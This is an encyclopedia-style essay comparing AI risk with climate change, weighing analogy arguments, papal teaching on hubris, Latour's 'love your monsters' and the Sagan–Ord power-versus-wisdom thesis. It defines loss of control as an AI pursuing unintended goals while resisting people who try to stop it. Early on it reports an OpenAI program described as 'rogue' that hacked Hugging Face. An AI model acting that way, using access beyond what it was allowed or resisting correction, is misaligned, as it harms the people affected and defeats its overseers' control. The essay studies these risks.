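# Comparisons between AI risk and climate change as threats of human making

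## What is being compared, and the kinds of comparison

Artificial intelligence (AI) and climate change are both human-made dangers, and scientists, politicians and campaigners have compared them for years, usually to argue about which deserves more alarm or whether either does. The comparison returned to the news in September 2026, as world leaders gathered at the United Nations. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, named "runaway" AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as existential threats, as Rafizadeh recounts in *Addressing Guterres' triad of 'existential threats'*. President Trump told the General Assembly that the people now warning about AI were the same ones who had said global warming would kill everybody, according to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News. That same week, Chico Harlan's *Has AI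 overtaken climate change in threatening humanity with extinction?*, a New York Times article that Asharq Al-Awsat published in Arabic, described climate campaigners who feared losing what political attention they had.

### The two dangers

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes large-scale harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Misuse occurs when a person uses a system that works as built to do harm. Makrehchi (2025) notes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that a model able to assist with drug design may also help someone make a new pathogen. In an accident, nobody intends harm. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, described to Harlan a slow version in which people automate one process after another until the whole system runs itself, and then something goes wrong. People who speak of extinction worry most about loss of control.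 It usually involves misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended, and it requires a system capable enough to keep pursuing them when people try to stop it. Forecasts of loss of control mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and the still more capable systems that might follow.

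The line between accident and loss of control is not sharp. In July 2026 an OpenAI program that the Associated Press calls "rogue" hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the episode could count as either. It is good evidence that a system can act outside the bounds its makers intended, but much weaker evidence about civilisation-scale harm.

Climate change is the warming of the planet, together with its effects on weather, ice, seas and living things, caused mainly by burning coal, oil and gas and by clearing forests. These activities add carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases to the air. The gases let sunlight through but absorb part of the heat the ground gives off, so the surface warms. Much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the running total of emissions matters more than any one year's output. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC),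 the UN body that assesses climate research, estimated in 2021 that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the surface by about 0.45°C. At roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, each year of emissions adds a little under 0.02°C. The climate scientist Sarah Kapnick, interviewed by Roberts in *So how's the climate doing*, says the modelled link between accumulated gases and temperature has held steady.

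The harm also comes late. Oceans absorb most of the extra heat, ice sheets take centuries to adjust, and the sea keeps rising long after emissions stop. Temperatures do not fall quickly, so cutting emissions mostly prevents further warming and does little to reverse past warming. Rafizadeh puts recent years near or above 1.4°C over the pre-industrial level. Harlan writes that present policies and trends lead to 2.6°C of warming, compared with earlier projections of 4°C. Some parts of the climate may also have tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change is very hard to reverse.

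The word "existential" causes confusion in both fields. Researchers who study catastrophe reserve it for human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and they call very large harm short of that "catastrophic". Rafizadeh starts from much the same definition but then applies the word to small island states threatened by the sea. The sea does threaten the existence of such states, but a writer who treats this as a threat to the species, and compares it with a forecast of human extinction, is not comparing like with like.

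### Five claims that go under one name

The common-source claim is that one underlying cause produces both threats. The Common Dreams column *Trump, Nukes, AI, and Civilizational Suicide* describes that cause as a special human aptitude for knowingly destroying ourselves, with war, nuclear weapons, global warming and AI as the means.

The common-structure claim is weaker because it holds only that the two problems have the same form, whatever caused each. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren makes this claim by describing both as problems of global coordination that lack political will more than they lack technical fixes.

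Other writers claim that we can learn something about how to deal with AI from success or failure in dealing with climate change. Proposals for an AI counterpart to the IPCC depend on this claim. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists the IPCC among the precedents that scholars have used in designing institutions for AI.

Some comparisons rank the two dangers, and people disagree about which is greater. A contributor to the forum LessWrong argues in *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* that AI is at least as dangerous as climate change and will probably arrive much faster. Bhattacharya and Bera, in *Our house is on fire*, tell readers to fear climate change more than AI.

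Finally, some comparisons claim that AI risk and climate change inspire the same kind of fear, with an alarmed way of talking in common and perhaps little else. Trump's remark at the UN was one of these. (The Associated Press pointed out that the 2018 UN report he had in mind did not say that everyone would die.) A columnist makes the claim more hesitantly in The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, citing nuclear war and then climate change as earlier predictions of extinction that did not come true, but conceding that some of the AI scenarios seem likelier than the climate ones.

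Each of these claims can be true of a pair of dangers while the other four are false. This is easiest to see with dangers nobody is arguing about. A neglectful landlord may leave a building with damp walls and a blocked fire exit. Both dangers come from the landlord's neglect, but the damp spreads slowly and visibly, while the blocked exit does no harm until there is a fire, and knowing how to dry a wall doesn't help anyone clear an exit. Overfishing and the overuse of antibiotics share a structure, because each extra catch or prescription benefits someone while depleting a stock that everyone depends on. But a trawler's owner wants profit while a doctor wants to help a patient, and knowing how to set a fishing quota doesn't help a doctor decide when to prescribe.

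One field can borrow lessons from another even when their hazards differ in cause and form, as surgeons did when they adopted the checklist from pilots. Ranking two threats requires only a common scale, such as expected deaths per century for influenza and asteroid impacts. A resemblance between two alarms does not show whether either danger exists. In 1910, some people thought that gas in the tail of Halley's comet would poison the earth, and in 1999 many thought that computers would fail when the date changed to 2000. The comet was harmless, but the date fault was real, and programmers spent years repairing it.

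Writers move from one claim to another because one often partly supports the next. If two threats share a cause, there is some reason to expect them to share a form, and a shared form is the usual reason for applying lessons from one to the other. Dahlgren makes nearly all of these claims in one short post. Dahlgren finds points of no return, "doomers", and a threat from large companies that put commerce first in both debates, and hopes the AI safety community will do better than the world has done on climate. These claims may all be right, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

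### How an argument from analogy works

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave an influential account of such reasoning in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), using the physicist's comparison of gas molecules with billiard balls. Both move and collide, and Hesse called these known similarities the positive analogy. She called the known differences the negative analogy, such as the fact that billiard balls are coloured and shiny and molecules are not. The neutral analogy consists of the features of billiard balls that nobody has yet checked in molecules. These features are the reason for making the comparison, since predicting by analogy means expecting a feature of the familiar case to appear in the unfamiliar one.

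Hesse held that such a prediction is sound only if the similarities are causally connected, in the familiar case, to the feature being inferred, and no known difference breaks that connection. Suppose two houses have the same colour and the same architect, and the roof of one leaks. The shared architect is a reason to inspect the other roof, but the shared colour is not, and adding more similarities like colour would not make the prediction any sounder.

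The positive analogy between AI and climate change includes human origin and the great influence of a few very large companies, both of which Harlan mentions. It also includes externalities, which are costs that fall on people other than those who decide on the activity. The negative analogy includes the facts that carbon dioxide has no goals and does not act to defeat attempts to limit it, and that scientists have measured the climate for well over a century, while the AI systems in the worst forecasts do not yet exist. The neutral analogy contains most of what people want to know, such as whether states would keep an agreement on AI or whether the public would tire of the warnings.

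A carbon tax shows how the causal requirement works. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm to the climate wherever it is emitted, so a price per tonne follows the harm closely. A tax on computing power would do the same for AI only if harm from AI rises with the amount of computing. The likenesses just listed, human origin and large companies, are not evidence that it does, and a small model in the wrong hands might do more damage than a large one in careful hands. Similarly, if both dangers have a point of no return, that supports acting before it in both cases. It doesn't support the idea that we could see the point coming from a measurable trend in AI, as we may with a temperature threshold, because that depends on the mechanism, and the two mechanisms are quite different.

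### How the pairing arose

Bill McKibben, the American environmental writer whose book *The End of Nature* (1989) brought global warming to a general readership, treats climate change, AI and genetic engineering together as threats to the human enterprise in *Falter* (2019). In a 2026 newsletter, *A human environmentalism*, he still pairs climate change with AI, describing both as losses of meaning, but he calls the greenhouse effect "by far the biggest threat" to the world he was born into. Pairing the two threats and ranking them are separate comparisons, and one can accept either without the other.

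The most widely publicized ranking came from Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies present AI systems. In May 2023, shortly after resigning from Google, he told Reuters that he did not want to devalue climate change but that AI "might end up being more urgent", as Daniel (2023) reported in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*. The headline's "bigger threat" is a stronger claim than Hinton's "more urgent", because a smaller danger can be more urgent if it arrives sooner or if people have less idea what to do about it, which was part of Hinton's point.

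Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement, signed by Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It called for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It does not mention climate change, which is probably the best-known global danger. Pandemics and nuclear war are given only as examples, with no reason for choosing them, so the omission does not establish a ranking. The signatories asked the public to think of AI alongside those two threats, whereas Guterres made a different comparison in 2026.

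### Other comparisons for AI

Climate change is one of the less common analogies for AI. Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies in a 2023 survey, the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is used for, or what side effects it has. They include brains, aliens, slaves, electricity and nuclear weapons, but not climate change. The nearest is "environmental pollutant", which refers to the energy and materials that AI consumes, and so presents AI as one cause of climate change rather than as something similar to it. Harlan cites the International Energy Agency for a 50 percent rise in the electricity use of AI data centres in a year. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) shows that Maas's taxonomy is one of several, and a different one might include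 climate change. Hatz does name it among the analogies in use.

The choice of frame matters because each one draws attention to some remedies and away from others. Maas reports a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards policing and punishment, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. However, even with the virus metaphor, a majority still preferred law and order. Maas does not conclude that people should stop using analogies, and he doubts that they could. He holds that an analogy is never simply wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose.

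Nuclear technology is the main alternative to climate change as an analogy for AI governance. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. They cite similarities such as origins in a scientific breakthrough, both civilian and military uses, and the size of the possible harm. They also acknowledge large differences. Software is harder to detect and inspect than uranium, private firms lead the work where states once did, and no event has produced agreement on the danger as the bombing of Hiroshima did. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies a vocabulary for strategic rivalry, makes bold proposals thinkable, and provides warnings. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, on one account because it saw the plan as an attempt to make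 the American lead permanent.

This is a fair reply to critics who dismiss an analogy as soon as they find a difference, and it applies to climate change as much as to nuclear weapons. But Hesse's requirement still applies. The Baruch Plan is a warning for AI only if the cause of its failure, a rival's suspicion that the other side's lead would be locked in, is also present in AI.

Makrehchi compares AI to nuclear technology in its irreversible risks, to the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work, and to earlier waves of computing in the way it spreads. Using several comparisons seems more sensible than relying on one, and climate change can be added to the list on the same terms. The most advanced AI depends on specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, which makes it more like a bomb programme that needs scarce fissile material than like the burning of fuel in a billion engines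 and boilers. The climate comparison fits better than the nuclear one in another respect, because power stations warm the planet as a side effect of supplying electricity, and most AI developers likewise sell something that customers want and leave part of the risk with everyone else.

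## The view that both threats come from hubris

Some people who trace both threats to a common source say that source is hubris, meaning overconfidence in the human power to control things, combined with a refusal to accept limits. On this view, the same attitude that led people to overheat the planet is now leading them to build machines they may be unable to control. The most fully developed version is Catholic, and two popes worked it out over eleven years in a letter about the environment, a shorter one about the climate, and a third about AI.

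### The papal argument

Pope Francis (2015) treated damage to the environment as something to repent of in *Laudato si'*, his encyclical (a papal letter setting out Church teaching) on the care of the natural world. He quoted Patriarch Bartholomew, the most senior bishop of the Orthodox Church, who asks everyone to acknowledge their own share in the damage, however small, and counts changing the climate among the offences. But most people who do the damage don't feel that they are doing anything wrong, which Francis explained by an outlook he called the technocratic paradigm.

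Francis argues that for most of history people worked with the possibilities that things themselves offered, but that they now treat whatever is in front of them as shapeless material and try to get everything they can out of it. Changing the soil to suit a crop, instead of planting what suits the soil, is an example of the newer approach. In his account, people who are used to mastering material begin to think that goodness and truth follow automatically from technological and economic power, so they count every gain in power as progress and see no need to ask what the power is for. Endless growth then looks reasonable to them, because they see a limit as only something that engineers have not yet overcome.

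Francis traced all this to pride. Quoting his predecessor Benedict XVI, he wrote that people begin to misuse creation when they stop recognising anything higher than themselves. This is pride in the theological sense, which is more about taking God's place than about having a high opinion of one's talents.

Francis (2023) brought AI into the argument eight years later in *Laudate Deum*, a shorter text on the climate crisis that he published before a UN conference in Dubai. He wrote that recent years had confirmed his diagnosis, and he cited AI as evidence. He thought that AI and other new technologies start from the idea that technology can extend human abilities without limit. In 2015 he had written mainly about the mastery of nature, but he now saw people applying the same outlook to themselves, and he said that the paradigm "monstrously feeds upon itself". He noted that the lithium and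 silicon used in these technologies are finite, but he considered the ambition to overcome human limits a worse problem than the mining.

Francis considered people part of nature and able to live in it without harming it, and he pointed to indigenous cultures that had reshaped their surroundings for centuries without ruining them. He objected to power that recognises no limit, and repeated a joke by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov about an age so advanced that it was also the last. He ended *Laudate Deum* by saying that when human beings claim to take God's place, "they become their own worst enemies".

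"Confirmed" is too strong a word for the evidence Francis gives, since he names no AI system or developer. Some enthusiasts do talk as he describes, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects humans to merge with AI. But a hospital that uses AI to transcribe doctors' notes is not acting on a belief that humanity has no limits. His criticism applies much better to the ambition to build AGI than to AI in general.

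*Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical on AI, adopts the diagnosis of hubris and connects it to two stories about building. In the first, from the Book of Genesis, people who share one language start building a city with a tower reaching to heaven, because they want to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered. God confuses their language, and they scatter anyway. Leo faults the builders of Babel for their pride in needing nobody else and for their uniformity, which left room for only one language, one technology and one direction.

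He contrasts them with Nehemiah, a Jew in the service of the Persian king, who got permission to return to Jerusalem when its walls lay in ruins. Leo emphasizes that Nehemiah inspected the damage in silence before proposing anything, gave each family its own stretch of wall, and listened to people's worries. Both stories are about large construction projects, so Leo is not objecting to construction itself. He rejects a plain "yes" or "no" to technology. He writes that technology in the abstract is neither the solution to human problems nor evil, but that in practice it is never neutral, because it takes on the character of those who design, fund, regulate and use it.

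Leo then restates the technocratic paradigm as the habit of basing decisions only on efficiency, control and profit, so that nature becomes something to exploit and people become cogs. This is the closest he comes to naming a common source for environmental damage and the harms of AI. A company that values a forest only for its timber and a worker only for her output judges both by the same standard. Leo argues that AI makes the habit worse by encouraging people to think of a full life as one without weakness or uncertainty, and of themselves as projects to optimise. He teaches that weakness and limits are not errors to correct.

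He also observes, without relying on theology, that developers "cultivate" today's AI systems more than they build them, and that even developers have only a limited understanding of what goes on inside. This could support a charge of overconfidence against companies that spread the technology through hiring, lending and public services before they can explain how it works.

Leo worries that an algorithm will decide who gets a job or a loan with nobody answerable for the decision, that lonely people will lose the wish for real company, and that a few private firms will hold more power than many governments. Most of the dangers he discusses are not the ones people mean when they speak of extinction. Anyone who argues that hubris will lead to a catastrophic loss of control must also explain how an unhealthy outlook would produce a machine that escapes its makers. Leo's remarks on how little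 developers understand their systems provide only part of that explanation.

An atheist can accept much of the papal argument, including the claim that people who regard power as good in itself will stop asking what it is for. But an atheist doesn't share the popes' reason for respecting limits, that the world is God's gift and not ours to remake as we like. Writers outside the Church have had to find another reason or describe the failing differently.

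### Greed, refusal of limits and faith in prediction

McKibben bases his argument in *Falter* on what he calls the human game, meaning everything that people do together. He thinks the game has no final goal but should continue and stay human. Climate change threatens its continuation by shrinking the area where people can live well. AI and genetic engineering threaten its humanity, because a person whose parents chose her talents, or whose work a machine does better, may find that her efforts no longer mean much.

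McKibben holds a small number of very rich people responsible, more than humanity as a whole. The oil company Exxon learned from its own scientists around 1980 what its products would do to the climate, and then spent years encouraging public doubt. He connects such conduct with the novelist Ayn Rand, who taught that selfishness is a virtue and whose admirers include conservative politicians and technology investors who want no interference from government. The failing he describes is greed, along with a philosophy that excuses it. McKibben also asks for restraint, and he thinks the ability to choose not to do something we could do is special to human beings. But he places his hopes in two inventions, the solar panel and nonviolent protest.

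Paul Kingsnorth is an English novelist and former environmental campaigner who joined the Orthodox Church in 2021. He argues from the history of industry and the state as much as from scripture. In *Against the Machine* (2025), he describes a combined force of money, government power and technology, which he calls the Machine, that is replacing nature and inherited culture with a world wholly under human control. He traces the Machine to a refusal of limits that began in Eden, where the first humans preferred knowledge and power to communion with God. In his view, a green politics that covers hills with wind turbines only gives the Machine a different fuel. He also takes seriously the idea that the makers of AI are summoning something, not merely constructing it.

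His remedy is a discipline like that of monks, in which some people refuse certain devices and others give up as much of the technology as they can. This may well be a better way to live, but it is hard to see how giving up smartphones at home would slow the construction of data centres.

In *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, the Cornell political scientist Katzenstein (2025) blames both threats on a mistake about knowledge. He distinguishes "small" worlds, where people can calculate the odds, from "large" ones, where they cannot even list what might happen. Roulette would be a small world. The climate and the future of AI belong to large ones, but people act as if they stood outside them, like a mechanic in front of an engine. Katzenstein proposes the word "intravention" for what they actually do, which is to change a system that they are part of and that changes them in return.

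Katzenstein draws on the political scientist Bentley Allan to explain how the mechanic's attitude got into climate research. During the Cold War the American Defense Department wanted to modify the weather, and the research that followed treated the climate as a physical system that people could understand, predict and one day control. In AI, inventors work by intuition and tinkering, without really knowing why their systems perform as they do. Katzenstein ends by asking why humans keep overestimating their ability to predict and control the future, and he recommends humility, by which he means reducing harm and learning from experiments.

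This humility is uncomfortable for people on all sides. Katzenstein objects to p(doom), the probability that people in the industry give for an AI catastrophe, because it puts a number on something nobody can know. His account fits AI better than it fits climate change. Scientists have predicted the broad course of warming rather well, and governments went on burning fossil fuels despite those predictions, so trust in bad predictions was not the cause.

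The charge of hubris fits much better when Katzenstein turns to the remedies. One proposal is to cool the planet by spraying sulphur particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Katzenstein reports that this might worsen droughts affecting hundreds of millions of people. The spraying would also have to continue for many years, and if it stopped, temperatures would jump faster than ecosystems could adjust. People who have failed to control their emissions would therefore have to manage the atmosphere without interruption. He adds that supporters of such schemes sometimes write as though a single planner acted for the whole world.

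Leo XIV has a similar complaint about alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue human values. He does not call it useless, but he argues that unless the public can discuss which values go into the machines, those who control AI will impose their own on everyone else. In both fields, experts propose to deal with a dangerous power by giving a few people more of it, and if hubris shapes the remedies, it is more likely to have been there at the start. Francis made the same point about the climate in 2023, when he compared reliance on the next invention to papering over cracks. The proposed remedies are probably the best evidence for the hubris view, although whether hubris caused either threat is a harder question.

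Pride, greed, refusal of limits and faith in prediction often occur together but do not have to. An oil executive who believes his company's climate forecasts and hides them is greedy without being overconfident. A scientist who wants to cool the Arctic with particles may trust her model far too much and have no interest in profit. The failings also need different remedies. Laws and protests can restrain greed, but they do little for pride, for which the popes urge a change of heart. Better forecasting might even strengthen the faith in prediction that Katzenstein describes.

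### Where the fault lies in the old stories

Writers who blame hubris tend to reach for a myth, and in several of these myths something else goes wrong.

The word "pride" does not occur in the nine verses of Genesis that tell the story of Babel. God's stated concern is that people with a single language will be able to do whatever they plan. He intervenes before any harm has happened, the tower doesn't fall, and nobody dies. Leo's stress on uniformity is closer to the text than the popular version, in which God knocks down a tower because it is too tall. Even so, Babel is an odd image for these two dangers, because its builders cooperated too well, whereas governments facing climate change and AI can hardly cooperate at all. This is partly why Leo needs Nehemiah, as an example of people who work together without becoming alike.

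Prometheus steals fire from the gods and gives it to humanity. Hesiod, a Greek poet of about 700 BC, presents him as a cheat whom Zeus punishes along with the human race. *Prometheus Bound*, a tragedy traditionally credited to Aeschylus, presents him as a benefactor and Zeus as a tyrant. In both versions the offence is theft, and the fire never gets out of control. The myth therefore supports a charge of hubris only if the power taken belonged to someone else. The popes can say that it belonged to God. A secular environmentalist might reasonably say that a stable climate belongs to future generations, but the offence would then be closer to robbery than to pride.

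In Goethe's 1797 ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the apprentice orders a broom to fetch water, then forgets the word to stop it as the house floods. He splits the broom with an axe, but both halves continue fetching water. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control systems, used the story in 1960 to warn about machines that carry out their orders too literally, and it still illustrates misalignment well. It fits climate change a little less well, because people know how to stop emitting carbon dioxide, although stopping would not undo the warming already caused. The apprentice's fault is that he started something before learning how to end it. His master uses the same magic safely, which suggests that the apprentice should learn to control magic rather than give it up. But that lesson depends on the master coming home, and nobody yet has his command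 of the climate or of a superhuman AI.

Mary Shelley gave *Frankenstein* (1818) the subtitle *The Modern Prometheus*. Victor Frankenstein, a student, brings a creature to life and runs away from it in horror. Everyone else rejects it too, and it kills the people he loves. Victor blames his own ambition, and he tells his story as a warning to an explorer who is risking a ship's crew to reach the North Pole. On his deathbed he partly takes the warning back, saying that another man may succeed where he failed. The creature blames loneliness, so the moral of the story depends on which of them the reader believes.

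### Latour's objection

In *Love Your Monsters*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour (2012) argues that Frankenstein's crime was abandoning his creature, not inventing it through hubris and advanced technology. Latour believes the creature's claim that it was good until misery made it a fiend. He writes that people have likewise failed to look after their technologies and then blamed the technologies for what went wrong. The essay appeared in the journal of the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian group that favours technological answers to environmental problems. Latour (2015) later recalled that the editors had extracted it from a long, favourable review he had written of their book.

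Latour's larger argument is that modern people expected control over nature to set them free from it, but each new technology has tied them to more things that need attention. Because they expected freedom, unintended consequences such as global warming shock them. People who expect these ties will find such consequences normal and stay to deal with them. In his view, environmentalists who tell people to repent, limit themselves and leave nature alone are therefore repeating Frankenstein's flight from the laboratory. He cites France's national parks, which contain post offices and subsidised cows and need constant work to keep them looking natural.

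Latour reads the precautionary principle, a rule about acting under scientific uncertainty, in the same way. He thinks it lets people act without certainty, provided they follow the consequences all the way through. Its opponents, and many of its supporters, think it forbids any action until someone has proved it safe. Latour recalls that in the 1980s French officials waited for experts to agree while hundreds of patients received blood contaminated with the AIDS virus, so waiting did not keep people safe. The publisher's summary, the Breakthrough Institute's *The Monsters of Bruno Latour*, compares makers of technology to parents, because technologies go wrong as children do and nobody can make a perfect one.

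Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern Monsters* extends the point to AI. Elon Musk has called AI "our greatest existential threat", and he is working to colonise Mars, which the article presents as a refuge if AI goes rogue. On Latour's reading, such an escape would repeat Frankenstein's mistake of abandoning his creation.

In *Love Your Scapegoats*, the Australian ethicist Clive Hamilton replies by changing the plot of *Frankenstein*. In his version, Frankenstein is only an anxious assistant, and the true maker is his chemistry teacher, Professor Waldman. Waldman stays, delighted with the creature, then makes more and uses them to gain power over everyone else. A man who flees in disgust has at least noticed that something is wrong, and Hamilton thinks the greater fault lies with those who glory in mastery and admit no harm. He says the enemy is Exxon,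 not oil, which puts him close to McKibben.

Hamilton also objects to the religious side of Latour's argument, which tells people to show their creations the same patience that God shows to his. Someone who trusts a patient God always to put things right, Hamilton argues, may let precaution turn into recklessness, and no amount of later care can bring back an extinct species or quickly remove carbon dioxide from the air. Hamilton asks for a pause and then for wiser makers, since pinning a code of ethics to Waldman's laboratory wall would not be enough. In *The “Political Ecology” of Bruno Latour*, Neyrat also criticises Latour's essay for promoting technological development.

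Hamilton rewrites the novel more than he interprets it, but he is right that Latour leaves out people who neither flee nor care. The comparison to children has a further difficulty. Parents are stronger than their child for years and can use that time to correct it, but Frankenstein's creature was stronger than its maker from the first night. Care is expensive but still possible after greenhouse gases are emitted, since people can build sea walls and remove some carbon from the air. An AI system able to resist correction would need that care before it was built. A developer who did not yet know how to provide it would have to wait, so taking more care would mean building less, at least for a while.

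Latour is closer to the popes than his attack on repentance suggests. He too finds a sin in modern technology, the belief that mastery brings freedom from care, and he says explicitly that the wish for dominion is not the sin. Leo asks for clear responsibility at every stage, from the people who design a system to those who rely on it, which is close to what Latour means by following consequences through. Latour's objection applies more strongly to Kingsnorth, because withdrawing from a technology does leave it to others.

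### Can restraint be overconfident?

Anyone who calls for a halt is also claiming to control what a great many other people will do, which may be as hard to predict as the weather. *Frankenstein* contains an example. The creature asks for a companion, and Victor begins to make one but tears it apart because he fears that the pair might have children who would endanger humanity. His reasons are sound and unselfish, but the first creature is already at large and takes revenge by killing Victor's closest friend and his bride.

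Katzenstein cites the 2008 Beijing Olympics, for which the Chinese government closed polluting factories, stopped major building projects and restricted car use. Local carbon dioxide emissions fell by half. Some activists want to declare a climate emergency and act as drastically everywhere. Katzenstein thinks this might achieve astonishing results for a very short time. It would also give power to a few people in a few strong states, who would have to choose among measures whose effects they could not foresee. Cutting emissions by decree would then depend on a single planner, as schemes for dimming the sun do.

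Leo XIV can answer that he asks for something slower and more widely shared. He defends prudence, strict evaluation and sometimes a slower pace in adopting AI, and he denies that this is opposition to progress. He calls for laws, independent oversight, informed users and politicians who do their job, none of which requires anyone to foresee the whole course of the technology. Without such checks, he warns, people will hear that each change is necessary and inevitable, and those who control the data and the computing power will set the rules. The claim that nobody can stop these changes is also a prediction about a very uncertain matter, so someone who took Katzenstein's advice would distrust it as much as the confident claim that a treaty will work.

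The confidence needed to justify restraint also depends on what people have to give up. Fossil fuels still supply about 80 percent of the world's energy, so anyone who proposes ending their use must know a good deal about what will replace them and what will happen to people who go without in the meantime. Declining to build an AI more powerful than any that exists takes less knowledge because nobody depends on it yet, though sick people might wait years longer for a treatment it could have found.

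Partial restraint helps more with climate change than with AI risk. Francis pointed out that avoiding even a tenth of a degree of warming would spare many people some suffering. If a single developer could cause the worst AI outcomes by carrying on, restraint by all the others might only delay them. Leo asks for AI to be "disarmed", meaning freed from the contest for ever more powerful algorithms. A slower pace would be difficult to sustain while that contest continues.

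## The view that human power has outgrown human wisdom

Some people think that climate change and AI risk arise because humanity has become powerful faster than it has become wise. Unlike the charge of hubris, this view doesn't accuse anyone of a vice. A careful sixteen-year-old may still crash a lorry the first time she drives it, because she can't yet judge how long it takes to stop. People who hold this view mostly use "wisdom" to mean foresight about where an invention will lead and the institutions to act on that foresight. They mainly want better forecasting and better government, rather than the change of heart that the popes ask for.

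### From the bomb to AI

In 1956, the German philosopher Günther Anders remarked that people can make hydrogen bombs but cannot adequately imagine the consequences (quoted in a 2026 article by Jason Dawsey). Anders thought that feelings lag behind too, since a bomber crew can kill hundreds of thousands of people but nobody can mourn that many. He called the problem the Promethean gap, which Compact's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* describes as a widening distance between what people do and what they can imagine. In a passage that Aphelis reproduces, Anders says that the people who control the bomb are as incompetent as everyone else, and that this is "certainly not their fault".

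In 1959 Anders gave some students in Berlin a set of theses to discuss, which a Mexican journal has published as *Tesis para la Era Atómica*. In them he called modern people "inverted Utopians" because they build things they cannot picture, whereas ordinary utopians picture a society they cannot build. *Fear of AI is nothing new* applies the phrase to AI, which it suits better than the climate. Scientists have pictured global warming in some detail, and the public has more trouble feeling the danger than conceiving of it. With AI, even the developers don't know what their next system will be able to do. Anders's remedy was to practise fear, and the Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes him telling readers to force themselves to feel as much fear as the danger deserves.

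The German-American philosopher Hans Jonas turned a similar worry into a rule. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that older ethics dealt mostly with people close at hand, whereas modern technology affects distant generations and all of nature. He therefore required that the effects of our actions be compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life", as *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas' works* (2004) quotes him. He also held that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence, even for great improvements. *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, presents this as an answer to unlimited trust in progress.

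Jonas recommended what he called a heuristics of fear, because people often notice what they value only when they might lose it. He also held that when forecasts for a powerful technology conflict, the worse one should count for more. You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Heuristics of Fear* explains that this is because the bad outcome may be irreversible, not because it is more likely. Jonas contrasted engineers with natural evolution, which proceeds by many small steps and can survive its mistakes.

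Jonas's rule is hard to apply when both options have a frightening forecast. A government deciding whether to close a nuclear power station must weigh a possible meltdown against the coal that people would burn instead. Jonas could say that threats to the whole of humanity take priority, which would favour holding back an AI that might cause extinction, whatever people would lose by waiting. But people can invent an extinction story about almost anything, so Jonas needs a minimum standard of plausibility, and deciding which stories meet it takes foresight.

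The American astronomer Carl Sagan gave the view its best-known wording in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), where he wrote that our dangers come from science and technology but more fundamentally from having "become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". He imagined many planets on which intelligent beings discover the laws of nature and soon acquire the means to destroy themselves. Some set limits and survive, and others perish. Sagan had helped discover that smoke from a nuclear war might chill the earth, and in 1985 he testified to the US Congress about greenhouse gases. He said that dealing with them would take more friendship between nations than yet existed. In a later book he imagined a gun whose victim notices the wound only decades after the shot, an image that fits the delayed harm from carbon dioxide.

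The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord adopts Sagan's view in *The Precipice* (2020) and extends it to AI. In its description of the book, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity of which Ord is a trustee, lists climate change, engineered pandemics and unaligned AI as dangers that have followed nuclear weapons. Ord groups them together because people created them and each might destroy humanity's whole future. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that such human-made risks overtook natural ones only in the twentieth century.

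His evidence about natural risks is that our species has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards had carried even a 1 percent risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. We have no such record for the dangers we have made ourselves, which have existed for less than a century.

Ord (2020), in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*, says he is not telling a fable about hubris. He wants humanity to "reach for the Sun", since without technology it would achieve very little of what it could. But he speaks of civilizational vices, and he compares humanity to an adolescent who risks the rest of his life because he is thinking only of the next few hours. On that scale, an election cycle lasts about four hours. These are faults of humanity as a whole,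 and each politician may be behaving sensibly given when the next election is. A reviewer in the Church Times wanted more about the faults of individuals, and complained that Ord calls for wisdom while ignoring sin and the traditions that have taught wisdom for centuries.

### The argument and its premises

Sagan and Ord reason roughly as follows:

1. Power grows cumulatively, because each generation inherits the inventions of the last and adds its own.
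2. The capacity to govern that power grows slowly.
3. Past some point, a single error is irrecoverable.
4. So either wisdom must grow faster or power must grow more slowly.

The premise that human power has grown is mostly right. Knowledge accumulates and is very hard to destroy, although people can give up some of what they have built with it. For example, the world has cut its nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now. The power to protect people also accumulates, through vaccines, weather satellites and cheap solar panels, so growing power does not by itself show that danger is growing.

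Speaking of humanity's power as though one agent held it is misleading, as the Church Times reviewer also complains. Exxon's scientists foresaw global warming, and so did the governments of low-lying islands, which had no power to stop it. Some apparent failures of wisdom are cases in which wise people lacked the power to act.

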